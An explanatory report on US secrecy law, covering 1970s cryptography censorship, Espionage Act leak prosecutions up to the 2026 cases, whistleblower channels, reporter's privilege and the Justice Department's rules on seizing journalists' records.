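Academic cryptographers exposed this weakness in the late 1970s. Cryptography had long belonged mainly to governments, and in the United States to the National Security Agency (NSA). In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and a team at MIT soon produced a practical version. Strong codes could protect banks and private citizens, but the NSA feared they would make foreign messages harder to read.

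In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that cryptography papers might break arms export rules. That October Hellman presented two students' work for them at a conference, because Stanford's lawyer was less sure of being able to defend students. Nobody faced charges. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to stop scientists from publishing would be unconstitutional.

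George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. In April 1978 he received a secrecy order, which meant he could go to prison for discussing his own research. The government lifted the order in June, after his university protested publicly. The inventors of the Phasorphone, a device for scrambling telephone calls, also received a secrecy order that year. They went to the press, and the NSA withdrew the order within months.

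In 1979 the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, said that if the inventor had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". He was explaining how the law worked, but his explanation is hard to defend, because an idea that could have spread freely in a journal became secret when its inventor applied for a patent.

Inman wanted a law giving the NSA powers over cryptography like those the Energy Department had over nuclear research. Academics resisted, and the American Council on Education brought some of them together with the agency's general counsel to find a compromise. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send their papers to the NSA before publication, the agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would hear disputes. Authors could refuse to take part or reject the changes. Davida, a member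 of the group, dissented because he thought that any such review would harm research and that the NSA had not shown a need for it.

The scheme resembled the wartime press code, but people no longer had a war as a reason to cooperate. The NSA also had a problem that the wartime censors had faced with uranium, since explaining why a result was dangerous could reveal which codes the agency could break. Some researchers sent in their papers and others ignored the request. Open research continued to grow, and the methods that worried the NSA in 1977 later became the basis of secure communication on the internet.

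### How long secrecy can last

The best argument for restraining publication in advance is that some technical knowledge is very dangerous and nobody can take it back once it is published. Punishing the author afterward would not stop a foreign laboratory from using it. Even temporary secrecy can be worthwhile. Warren's example was Hitler's rockets, which came too late to change the Second World War. The Federation of American Scientists told him that the problem would extend beyond nuclear weapons and that genetic engineering might one day produce methods of destruction that nobody ought to publish.

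Critics reply that a government can't control the laws of physics or mathematics. Once the underlying science is public, other people can work out the same facts, as Hansen did while a judge was forbidding Morland to publish. British government cryptographers secretly discovered the main ideas of public-key cryptography a few years before the Americans, but keeping them secret did not stop the Americans from discovering them too.

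Some evidence suggests that secrecy delays the spread of ideas. Studies summarized in *Invention Secrecy Act* found that inventions kept secret for five years received 45 percent fewer citations in later patents and never caught up. But the citation gap may overstate the delay, because a rival who reinvents an invention has no reason to cite an unpublished version.

The hydrogen bomb is also ambiguous evidence. Very few countries have joined the five that had it in 1979. India says it tested one in 1998, though many experts doubt it, and North Korea tested what was probably one in 2017. Publishing Morland's article did not lead to the rapid spread Warren feared, but the information may still have been useful, since nobody knows how much time it saved anyone. The bomb probably spread slowly because countries also need plutonium or enriched uranium, factories and a willingness to face the political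 consequences. Governments can restrict the materials even after the design has become public. They had no similar way to restrict cryptography, because a mathematician could reproduce the work with little more than paper and a computer.

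## Prosecuting people who leak, and whether publishers can be charged

American judges rarely stop a story before it is published, so the government mostly enforces secrecy afterward, by prosecuting the person who leaked the information. Its main tool is the Espionage Act, which Congress passed in June 1917, two months after the country entered the First World War. In 2026 prosecutors used the Act against four people they accused of taking part in leaks to reporters, but they have never tried a newspaper under it for publishing a secret.

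### What prosecutors have to prove

No single law makes every leak a crime, according to Mulligan and Elsea's *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (2023), a survey written for Congress. Against people who talk to reporters, prosecutors mostly use two parts of the Espionage Act, sections 793(d) and 793(e) of the federal criminal code. They must prove that:

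- The information related to the national defense.
- The defendant either had lawful access to it, which 793(d) covers, or held it without authority, which 793(e) covers.
- The defendant willfully gave it to someone not entitled to receive it, or willfully kept it.
- The defendant had reason to believe it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country. Judges have mostly applied this requirement to spoken information and not to documents, so an official who hands over a report has less protection than one who describes it by telephone.

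The act does not make classification part of this test. Congress wrote it more than twenty years before Roosevelt's first secrecy order. In *Gorin v. United States* (1941), the Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly, to include "related activities of national preparedness", and held that helping a friendly country counts as much as helping an enemy. Lower courts have added that the government must have kept the information closely held. A Secret stamp is good evidence that it did, but a jury can find otherwise. Showing that an official misused the stamp may not clear a source, because the information may still relate to the national defense.

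Courts disagree about whether a conviction requires that the disclosure be potentially damaging. In 1988, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, Virginia and the Carolinas approved a jury instruction with this requirement. A trial judge in Washington, D.C., declined to impose it in 2013. Three of the four 2026 cases are in the appeals court's region. The fourth, against former FBI director James Comey, is in Washington, where other judges don't have to follow the 2013 ruling.

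To prove that a defendant acted "willfully," prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the law forbade the disclosure, but not that the defendant wanted to hurt the country. They can usually prove this knowledge with the secrecy agreement, which includes a warning to signers that a leak may be a crime.

Each count carries up to ten years in prison, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under a note in the U.S. Code's *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, prosecutors have ten years to bring a case instead of the usual five.

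Section 798, which Congress added in 1950, protects codes and communications intelligence, meaning what agencies learn by intercepting other people's messages. The information must be classified, but prosecutors need not show that the defendant had reason to expect harm from disclosing it. The section also expressly applies to anyone who "publishes" such information (U.S. Code, *Espionage and Censorship*, 2018), while section 793, as Judge Gurfein pointed out in 1971, does not. Prosecutors have never used section 798 against a publisher, but they have used it against sources, including Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI translator who received a 20-month sentence in 2010 for giving secrets to a blogger.

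### Why a good motive is no defense

At Daniel Ellsberg's trial in 1973, his lawyer asked him why he had copied the Pentagon Papers. The prosecutor objected, and the judge would not let Ellsberg answer. The lawyer protested that he had never heard of a case in which a defendant could not tell the jury why he had acted, but the judge stood by his ruling.

Judges have generally taken the same view since. The jury has to decide whether the defendant knew the disclosure was unlawful, and someone who leaks to expose a crime may still know that. Judges therefore tend to exclude evidence about the defendant's motive or the benefits of publication as irrelevant. The act has no clause that lets a jury weigh the public benefit, though a separate section punishes spying for a foreign government more severely. Defendants can give their reasons at sentencing, and the judge may take them into account.

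British law is no more lenient. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper, could not argue in his defence that he had acted in the public interest.

A reasonable argument for barring a public-benefit defense is that allowing it would let anyone with a clearance act on their own judgment about which secrets to keep, and the government might have to reveal more secrets in court to prove that judgment wrong. But the rule also means that a jury can convict someone who exposed an illegal program without ever hearing that the program was illegal.

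### Lawful channels for people with clearances

People with clearances can lawfully report wrongdoing, but only to those legally authorized to hear it. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If this process fails, employees may go to the committees themselves, but they must first tell the agency head, through the inspector general, and follow instructions for protecting the secrets involved.

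An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a lie to Congress, but not a disagreement about policy. If a classified AI project counts as an intelligence activity, an engineer on it who believes managers hid alarming test results might have a valid complaint, but a colleague who thinks the whole project is reckless probably would not.

Whistleblowers are not authorized to give classified information to reporters. The general whistleblower law protects federal employees who tell the public about lawbreaking or waste, but not if they disclose information that an executive order requires them to keep secret. The Congressional Research Service notes that whistleblower rules may give officials some relief from workplace discipline, but the rules do not provide a defense to an Espionage Act charge.

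Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, used official channels before he went to the press, but this did not protect him from prosecution. He helped a Pentagon inspector general investigate a wasteful surveillance program and spoke to congressional staff, and later talked to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter. Prosecutors charged him in 2010 with keeping secret papers at home, but their case failed, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

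Official whistleblower channels sometimes work. In 2019 a CIA officer complained that Donald Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks. Congress received it after a public fight, and it led to Trump's first impeachment. A complaint about a more obscure program might have had no one to fight for it. Whistleblowers also have to trust the inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen inspectors general in one night, including the Pentagon's.

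Members of Congress can also make a secret public without going to prison, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Few members have been willing to do the same.

### From Ellsberg to Hale

Prosecutors charged Ellsberg and Anthony Russo, a friend who had helped with the photocopying, with conspiracy, theft and espionage. Ellsberg faced up to 115 years in prison. During the trial the government admitted that a team working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. It also could not find its records of phone calls on which it had overheard him. On May 11, 1973, the judge declared a mistrial and dismissed the charges permanently, so the jury never decided whether the leak was espionage.

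In 1984 Samuel Morison, a Navy intelligence analyst who also worked part-time for a British publisher of military reference books, sent *Jane's Defence Weekly* three secret satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. A jury convicted him under the Espionage Act, and he received a two-year sentence. On appeal he argued that Congress had meant to punish spies, not people who gave information to the press. The appeals court rejected this in 1988 because the act refers to "any person not entitled to receive" the information, which includes a journalist. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Bill Clinton pardoned Morison in 2001, but the pardon did not change the precedent.

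Before 2009 the government had brought only three cases of this kind, by the usual count. Barack Obama's Justice Department charged eight people: Leibowitz, Drake, Chelsea Manning, Stephen Kim, Jeffrey Sterling, John Kiriakou, Edward Snowden and Donald Sachtleben. Some of the investigations had started under George W. Bush. Computers had also made sources much easier to find, because offices now logged who opened a file and whom employees emailed.

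Such totals depend on what counts as a media leak. The Reporters Committee keeps the fullest chart, and *The John Bolton indictment probably counts as a media leak case* explains which cases qualify. The chart covers Espionage Act cases in which the government alleges that someone disclosed defense information intending it to reach the public through some form of media. This excludes spies and officials who only took papers home. The chart includes David Petraeus, the former CIA director, who gave his biographer notebooks full of secrets, although he eventually pleaded guilty under a different law. Counting him brings the Obama total to at least nine.

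The sentences in the best-known cases of the next decade ranged from about one year to just over five:

| Source | What the story was about | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Kim, State Department contractor | North Korea's likely response to sanctions | 13 months (2014) |
| Jeffrey Sterling, former CIA officer | A CIA plan to give Iran flawed nuclear designs | 42 months (2015) |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | Russian attempts to hack American election systems | 63 months (2018) |
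| Terry Albury, FBI agent | The FBI's rules for informants and surveillance | 48 months (2018) |
| Daniel Hale, former intelligence analyst | Drone strikes and how officials chose targets | 45 months (2021) |

Sterling, who denied being the source, was the only one of the five to go to trial. The others pleaded guilty, so a jury never tested the government's evidence that their leaks had endangered anyone. Albury's was the second leak prosecution of Trump's first term, after Winner's, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USA v. Terry Albury*. A court-martial sentenced Manning, a soldier who gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks, to 35 years in prison. Obama released her after about seven.

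Critics often compare Petraeus, who got probation and a fine, with Kim, who went to prison over a conversation about a single report. John Bolton's case complicates the comparison a little, because it shows that high rank no longer guarantees a misdemeanor, at least for a former official who has become one of the president's critics. Prosecutors indicted the former national security adviser in October 2025 on eight counts of transmitting defense information and ten of retaining it. They said he had sent more than a thousand pages of diary-like notes to two relatives, apparently with a book in mind, although the Reporters Committee points out that none of the secrets listed in the charges appeared in the book. Law360's *John Bolton Pleads Guilty In Classified Info Case* reported that he pleaded guilty in June 2026. The deal reduced the charges and capped his prison term at five years, according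 to EFE's *Un exasesor de Trump se retracta y se declara culpable* (2026).

### The four cases of 2026

Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems engineer for a government contractor in Maryland, was the first. The FBI arrested him on January 8, and a grand jury indicted him two weeks later on five counts of transmitting defense information and one of retaining it, all under section 793(e). The Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention* alleges that he printed or copied intelligence reports in a secure room, carried them out and passed information from them to a reporter, who contributed to at least five articles that used it. Agents say they found his messages to the reporter on his phone, including one in which he allegedly wrote that he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone asked questions. The announcement does not explain why investigators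 first suspected him. In the same investigation, agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a reporter at The Washington Post.

Courtney Williams worked for a secret Army unit at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, until 2016, and later settled a discrimination complaint against it. A journalist's 2025 book and article quoted her by name about her mistreatment there. The details match Seth Harp's reporting on Delta Force, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Army veteran charged under Espionage Act for sharing classified details* (2026). Prosecutors charged her in April with four counts under section 793(d), alleging that she also disclosed the unit's tactics and its members' names. They cite more than ten hours of calls and 180 text messages with the journalist, as well as her own social media posts. A magistrate judge put her under house arrest to await trial.

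Much of the case against Williams concerns spoken information, so her state of mind matters more than it would if she had handed over documents. The Justice Department's *Former Army Employee and Top Secret Clearance Holder Arrested and Charged* quotes a message she allegedly sent on publication day, worrying about "the amount of classified information being disclosed". Prosecutors will presumably use it to show that she knew she had broken the law. Her lawyers could answer that it shows she was surprised by what the journalist had printed. Harp has called her a courageous whistleblower.

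On October 23 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, who worked for a CIA contractor, and charged him with transmitting defense information to a journalist he was dating. Her newsletter, *Capital & Empire*, had published CIA assessments about Israel and the war on Iran. The FBI's affidavit does not name her, but *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026) identifies her as Aída Chávez.

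The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) describes the evidence in the affidavit. At the government building where Brinksman worked, no more than six people had opened the newsletter, and investigators identified only him as having opened all five articles and all five matching secret reports. The reports allegedly had nothing to do with his job. The FBI also traced more than 800 calls or attempted calls between Brinksman and the journalist, according to Edelson's *CIA contractor accused of leaking US reports on Israel to journalist girlfriend* (2026). Couples call each other often anyway, so the access logs are much stronger evidence than the calls. At the time of his arrest, Brinksman faced a criminal complaint, which prosecutors can file before a grand jury has considered the case.

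In the most unusual case, prosecutors filed two Espionage Act counts against Comey on October 5, exactly ten years after a leak to The New York Times and just before the deadline for charging it. They used a "criminal information", a document prosecutors can file without a grand jury. Albury's prosecutors also used one in 2018, but he had agreed to plead guilty, and Comey has not. Comey's lawyers say that someone else passed the information to the reporter and that two earlier investigations ended without charges, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). In August a grand jury subpoenaed Comey's longtime adviser Daniel Richman, as Fox News' *New federal grand jury subpoena issued to former James Comey advisor* (2026) reported.

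Law360's *DOJ's New Comey Case May Get Stuck In Procedural Weeds* calls it an "open legal question" whether such a filing pauses the statute of limitations. At a hearing on October 30, Judge Trevor McFadden put off deciding whether to dismiss the case. Prosecutors told him that a grand jury was still hearing evidence and hinted that it concerned events extending into 2017, which would give them more time, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. judge puts off decision in Comey case* (2026). McFadden warned that grand juries in Washington had become harder to persuade.

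### Can the government charge a publisher?

In 1942 the government came closer than at any other time to prosecuting a newspaper for printing a secret. On June 7 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the Navy had known in advance of Japan's plan to attack Midway, and it named many of the Japanese ships. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had apparently seen a Navy message based on decoded Japanese signals. A careful reader in Tokyo might have concluded that the Americans had broken the code.

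The case had problems from the start. Nathaniel Howard of the Office of Censorship called the story "such a borderline case that no action should be taken", according to the FBI's *Newspaper Story Carried in Chicago Tribune and Other Papers Concerning Midway Battle* (1942). Navy officials in Hawaii first reported that Johnston had signed the usual promise to submit his stories to military censors, then admitted that he had signed only a release in case of injury. Howard believed Johnston was the only correspondent who had never made the full promise.

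A grand jury in Chicago heard the evidence that August. To show that the story was dangerous, Navy experts would have had to explain what it revealed, but the Navy refused to let them because that would have spread the secret further. The grand jury declined to indict anyone. Japan seems not to have noticed the article. Eight years later, Congress included the word "publishes" in section 798, which would make a similar case easier to bring, though prosecutors would still risk drawing attention to the secret.

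The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects a newspaper from prosecution for printing defense secrets. Justice White thought in 1971 that it might not. The closest later decision is *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Someone had illegally recorded a phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, and a radio host, Fred Vopper, played the tape on the air. The Court ruled six to three that he was not liable, because the subject was of public concern and he had played no part in the recording.

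That reasoning would help a reporter who received a leaked document, but two of the six justices wrote separately to limit their decision to the facts of the case, which included an apparent threat of violence on the tape. A court might also give more weight to military secrets than to the privacy of union negotiators.

In 2005 prosecutors charged Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, two lobbyists for the American Israel Public Affairs Committee. They had allegedly heard secret defense information from a Pentagon analyst, Lawrence Franklin, and repeated it to journalists and Israeli officials. Neither lobbyist held a security clearance or had promised the government secrecy, so they were in much the same position as reporters.

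Judge T. S. Ellis ruled in 2006 that the act could apply to them, but only if prosecutors proved that the men knew the information was closely held and potentially damaging, knew that disclosing it was unlawful, and had reason to believe it would hurt the United States or help another country. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2009. The ruling is useful to journalists because it requires prosecutors to prove so much, but worrying because it means people outside the government can commit the crime.

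Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, is the only publisher to be convicted. A 2019 indictment charged him with 17 Espionage Act counts, three of them based solely on publishing documents that named people who had helped American forces. The others mostly accused him of obtaining documents or encouraging Manning to supply them. In June 2024, after five years in a British prison, he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose defense information, and the judge sentenced him to the time he had already served. He told her he had believed the First Amendment protected his work. Because he pleaded guilty, no court had to rule on whether it did, and his plea does not bind judges in other cases. But it showed prosecutors that they could get a conviction for conduct that included much of what reporters do.

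No American court has therefore decided whether the government may punish a journalist who merely accepted a true and newsworthy secret from a willing source and published it. It is also unclear how far a reporter can encourage a source before the two become conspirators. Reporters routinely ask for documents and suggest safe ways to send them. The Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) mentions that the journalist in Brinksman's case had written online, "I also accept leaks." It announced charges only against Brinksman, but prosecutors presumably thought the line was relevant.

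Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for anyone, including a journalist, to disclose certain leaked information knowing that doing so would be damaging. British governments have rarely tried to use this provision.

### The argument over enforcement

The Justice Department justifies prosecuting sources by saying they broke a promise. John Eisenberg, who runs its national security division, called the alleged leak in Brinksman's case "a betrayal of his oath". CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in the same announcement that such disclosures endanger intelligence sources, operations and officers. Officials also want to deter others, and the FBI described Williams's indictment as a warning to all current and former clearance holders.

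These concerns are serious. A report about a foreign government's private plans can tell that government where to look for an informant, and a soldier's name may remain dangerous to reveal for years. The person leaking usually has only some of the relevant information. Still, officials raised these concerns in press releases that did not identify any actual damage, and prosecutors do not have to prove any to win a conviction.

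The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Espionage Act* newsletter replies that the law is so vague and broad that governments can use it against whistleblowers and political enemies. The group defends Comey on this point, though it notes that the FBI led many leak investigations under him. It wants Congress to pass a reform bill named after Ellsberg. Seth Stern, its chief of advocacy, called the Williams case "retaliatory" because she had exposed sexual harassment in an elite unit. She could be right about the harassment and also have revealed tactics she had promised to protect, but current law gives a jury no way to weigh one against the other. A public-benefit defense would at least make prosecutors explain to a jury what harm the disclosure had done.

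### Why most leaks go unpunished

Even in 2026, the great majority of people who gave secrets to reporters faced no charges. Between 2005 and 2009, intelligence agencies reported 183 leaks to the Justice Department, and the FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects.

Officials usually explain the rarity of leak prosecutions by the difficulty of finding sources and the risk of revealing more secrets at trial. David Pozen, a law professor, argued in "The Leaky Leviathan" (2013) that this is only part of the explanation, and that presidents tolerate leaks because they benefit from them. Senior officials constantly give reporters information to promote a policy or test how the public will react. Pozen calls these authorized disclosures "plants", and he calls the many that fall between a plant and a true leak "pleaks". If the government punished every true leak, readers would know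 that any unpunished anonymous disclosure was official propaganda. When most leaks go unpunished, readers can't tell which disclosures are plants, so they are more likely to believe them.

Pozen also thought officials had other ways to punish each other, such as cutting a colleague out of meetings. Congress and the press put up with a very secretive executive partly because so much leaks. He saw the rise in prosecutions under Obama as a limited adjustment that left this arrangement in place.

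His account fits some recent cases well. Perez-Lugones, Williams and Brinksman were the kind of people who had always been most exposed to prosecution, since none of them was senior enough to plant stories for the White House. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the timing of air strikes on Yemen in a group chat that mistakenly included the editor of *The Atlantic*, and nobody faced charges. The disclosure was accidental, but a contractor who had made the same mistake would probably have lost at least a security clearance.

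The Comey and Bolton cases fit Pozen's account less well. Pozen expected senior officials to be fairly safe because each administration knows that its own members leak and that a successor could prosecute them. That restraint weakens if a president uses leak cases against his critics and does not worry about what the next president will do. Trump's willingness to let a subordinate declassify at will may weaken it further, since officials who can release secrets openly have less need to tolerate leaks as cover. Finding sources has also become easier. In Brinksman's case, investigators could compare a list of people who had opened five reports with a list of people who had read five articles. This method works far better against a contractor at a monitored terminal than against a cabinet secretary who tells a reporter something over lunch.

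## How investigators identify reporters' sources

Investigators usually begin a leak inquiry with the government's own records and turn to the reporter's only if those fall short. Reporters have little legal protection once that happens. The Supreme Court has refused to excuse them from testifying to grand juries, and Congress has never passed a law to protect their sources. The Justice Department loosened its own rules on the subject in 2025, and reporters can't enforce them in court. In 2026 prosecutors demanded testimony or records from reporters at three major newspapers. Judges blocked or narrowed several of these demands, mostly because prosecutors had asked for too much or asked too soon.

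### From access lists to phone records

An inquiry normally begins when an agency tells the Justice Department that one of its secrets has appeared in print. The department has traditionally replied with eleven questions, including whether the story is accurate, how widely the agency had circulated the information, and whether it would declassify enough for a trial. Many inquiries go no further. Investigators have too many suspects if thousands of people could open the classified report, but they may have only a dozen if the information was held in a compartment, which only specifically approved people can access.

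Agents then check the list of people with access against internal logs, which can show who opened or printed a document, who entered a building, and whom employees called or emailed from work. In 2017 the NSA found that six people had printed a report that an online news site had obtained. One of them, Reality Winner, had exchanged emails with the site on her work computer. The emails were about a podcast, but they gave the FBI enough reason to go to her house, where she admitted the leak.

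If several suspects remain, or if prosecutors want stronger evidence for a trial, they have four main ways to get information from or about a reporter:

- A **subpoena** can order a reporter to testify or hand over notes, or order a phone company to hand over call records. Prosecutors can issue one for a grand jury without asking a judge first.
- A **2703(d) order**, named after a section of the federal criminal code, can make an email or social media company disclose whom a customer wrote to and when. Prosecutors must give a judge specific facts showing that the records are relevant.
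- A **3123 order** makes a company record the numbers or addresses a customer contacts from then on.
- A **search warrant** lets agents seize devices or read messages. A judge must find probable cause to believe that the search will produce evidence of a crime.

A judge can also forbid a company to tell a reporter that investigators have demanded the reporter's records, so the reporter can't object until investigators already have them. Lists of contacts don't show what anyone said, but they may be enough to identify a source if, for example, only ten people had read a secret report and one of them called the reporter the day before the story ran.

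### Branzburg v. Hayes

Reporters have long claimed a legal right, known as reporter's privilege, not to name confidential sources. The Supreme Court considered this claim in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), which combined the cases of three reporters who had resisted testifying to grand juries. The Court ruled against them by five votes to four. Paul Branzburg of the Louisville *Courier-Journal* had watched two people make hashish. Paul Pappas, a television reporter, had spent about three hours inside a Black Panther headquarters in Massachusetts, and Earl Caldwell of *The New York Times* covered the Panthers in California.

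Justice Byron White wrote for the majority that the public has a right to "every man's evidence", and that reporters must answer a grand jury's questions like other citizens. He doubted that many sources would stop talking as a result. He also saw no good way for judges to decide who counted as a journalist, since the First Amendment protects a "lonely pamphleteer" as much as a big newspaper. He wrote that Congress and the states could pass laws giving reporters a privilege not to testify.

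Justice Lewis Powell cast the fifth vote but wrote a short separate opinion. He thought a reporter could ask a judge to cancel a subpoena if the investigation was not in good faith, if the information had only a "remote and tenuous" connection to it, or if law enforcement had no legitimate need for the source's name. He wanted judges to balance press freedom against the duty to testify in each case. Because of Powell's opinion, Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented, later joked that the vote might have been four and a half to four and a half.

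Lower courts have disagreed about Powell's opinion ever since. Many have relied on it to recognize a qualified privilege, under which someone who wants a source's name must show that it matters to the case and that they can't get it elsewhere. Judges apply the privilege most readily in civil lawsuits and least readily in grand jury investigations, where leak cases begin.

The government's argument still follows White's. A person who sees a robbery has to testify about it, even after promising the robber silence. A reporter in a leak case is closer to the alleged crime than most witnesses, because the crime is giving the reporter the information. Often nobody else was present, and the suspect has a right not to testify.

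Reporters reply that the law already excuses lawyers, clergy and psychotherapists from repeating what people tell them in confidence, because otherwise people would not confide in them. The comparison is fair, but a lawyer's privilege does not cover conversations that help a client commit a crime, and in a leak case prosecutors say the conversation was the crime. The reporters' better argument is that some of these conversations expose government lawbreaking that the public would otherwise never learn about. White gives little weight to this argument.

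### James Risen and the Fourth Circuit

The most important later ruling on leaks came from the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. Prosecutors wanted James Risen, a New York Times reporter, to testify at the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer accused of leaking the agency's Iran plan to Risen. The trial judge excused Risen from naming his source, but the appeals court reversed her decision in July 2013 by two votes to one.

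The majority held that a reporter has no First Amendment privilege, even a qualified one, to refuse to testify in a criminal case about a crime the reporter witnessed or took part in, unless prosecutors are acting in bad faith or to harass. Judge Roger Gregory dissented and would have weighed the public's interest in the story. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2014.

Risen said he would go to jail rather than name anyone. Prosecutors did not call him, and in January 2015 a jury convicted Sterling largely on records of his phone calls and emails with Risen. The conviction undercut the claim that the government needed Risen's testimony. It also showed that a reporter's refusal to testify may not protect a source, because prosecutors can use records of calls and emails instead.

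The ruling still binds federal judges in Virginia and Maryland, where the CIA, the Pentagon and the NSA have their headquarters. Nearly every state protects reporters' sources to some extent, but state laws don't bind federal prosecutors. The PRESS Act, a bill to create a federal shield law, would stop the government from forcing journalists to identify sources, or getting journalists' records from phone and internet companies, except in situations such as an imminent threat of violence. The House of Representatives passed it without opposition in January 2024. That November Donald Trump told Republicans to kill it, and Senator Tom Cotton blocked it in December. Congress had still not passed it by spring 2025 (Ballard Spahr, 2025), and the reporters in the 2026 cases had no federal shield law to rely on.

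### The Privacy Protection Act

Congress has given journalists some protection against searches. In 1971 police searched the offices of *The Stanford Daily*, a student newspaper, for photographs of a violent protest. The Supreme Court upheld the search in 1978, and Congress responded with the Privacy Protection Act of 1980. The act generally forbids officials to search for or seize notes, drafts and other materials held by people who intend to publish. Officials have to use a subpoena instead, which the journalist can contest before handing anything over.

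The act protects journalists less in leak cases. It lets agents search if they have probable cause to believe the journalist committed the crime the material relates to. Usually that crime can't be just receiving or possessing the material, because agents could then search almost any newsroom that held a leaked document. But Congress made an exception for national defense information, classified information and Restricted Data. A journalist can sue for damages over an illegal search, but the act does not stop prosecutors from using what agents found.

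In 2010 an FBI agent used this exception to read the emails of James Rosen, the Fox News reporter in Stephen Kim's case. The agent told a judge there was probable cause to believe that Rosen was at least an accomplice. Prosecutors never charged him. Newspapers reported the agent's statement in May 2013, adding to an uproar that had begun a few days earlier over phone records.

### How the news media rules changed

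The Justice Department has had rules on seeking reporters' testimony for more than fifty years. The 2013 Code of Federal Regulations required prosecutors who wanted a reporter's phone records to try reasonable alternatives first, limit the period the records covered, and draw the subpoena as narrowly as possible.

On May 10, 2013, the Justice Department told the Associated Press that it had secretly obtained records for more than twenty of its phone lines, covering about two months of 2012. More than a hundred journalists worked in the offices that used those lines. Investigators were looking for the source of a story about how the CIA had foiled a bomb plot in Yemen. They said they had interviewed more than 550 people before seeking the AP's records.

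According to the Justice Department, Donald Sachtleben, a former FBI bomb technician, became a suspect only after investigators compared the AP's call records with other evidence. This is probably the best example of a reporter's records solving a case that ordinary methods had not. The demand for the records also exposed the calls of many people who had nothing to do with the leak, and the AP had no chance to ask a judge to narrow it.

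In 2014, Attorney General Eric Holder tightened the Department of Justice's rules on obtaining information from journalists. The department's *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* extended the rules to search warrants and made advance notice to news organizations the normal practice, but still allowed prosecutors to seek a reporter's records in a leak case.

In 2021 the Justice Department disclosed that prosecutors in Trump's first term had secretly sought records of reporters at The Washington Post, CNN and The New York Times. Joe Biden told a reporter that such efforts were "simply, simply wrong" (Ballard Spahr, 2022). The department hadn't planned to change its policy, but in July 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland issued a memo banning prosecutors from using subpoenas, court orders or warrants to get information from journalists about their newsgathering. The exceptions included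 agents of foreign powers and cases where someone was in imminent danger. Garland made the policy a regulation in October 2022.

Because the ban was only a regulation, a new administration could remove it. Attorney General Pam Bondi did so on April 25, 2025. In her memo, the Department of Justice's *Updated Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025), she complained of employees leaking "sensitive information" to the media, a much wider category than classified information. The replacement regulation took effect a week later.

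The Department of Justice's *Policy Regarding Obtaining Information* (2025) said that the ban had "unduly hindered" efforts to subpoena journalists who had worked with federal employees to leak protected material. It also said that some employees were leaking to undermine their agencies' policies. It gave no example of an investigation the ban had blocked, but the ban must have made some leaks harder to solve, since the AP's phone records had led investigators to Sachtleben.

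### What the rules now require

The current text is a modified version of the 2014 rules. It calls subpoenas, court orders and warrants against journalists "extraordinary measures". According to the eCFR's *Policy regarding obtaining information*, the government's online edition of the regulation as it stood in August 2026, the main conditions are:

- The attorney general must personally approve the demand, with limited exceptions such as emergencies.
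- Prosecutors should have reasonable grounds, from sources other than the reporter, to believe that a crime occurred and that the information is essential.
- They should have made all reasonable attempts to get it elsewhere and, in most cases, have tried to negotiate with the reporter.
- The demand should be narrow and cover a limited period.
- In a leak case, the head of the agency certifies that the harm is significant, that the information was properly classified, and that the agency still supports the investigation.
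- Reporters must get notice before prosecutors take their records from a company, unless the attorney general finds a compelling reason to delay. Prosecutors then have up to 45 days after receiving the records to tell the reporter, or 90 with an extension.

These conditions are sensible, and several would have hindered prosecutors in 2026 if anyone could have enforced them. But most only describe what prosecutors "should" do. An employee who skips the attorney general's approval may be reprimanded, but under its final paragraph, the policy gives nobody a right they can enforce against the government. So the attorney general, whom the rules restrain, is also the main judge of whether the department has followed them.

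### The search of Hannah Natanson's home

On January 14, 2026, FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, who covered the federal workforce for The Washington Post. They took her phone, two laptops, a sports watch, an audio recorder and a hard drive. *In the matter of the search of the real property and premises* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026) states that the Justice Department had never before searched a journalist's home in a national security leak case.

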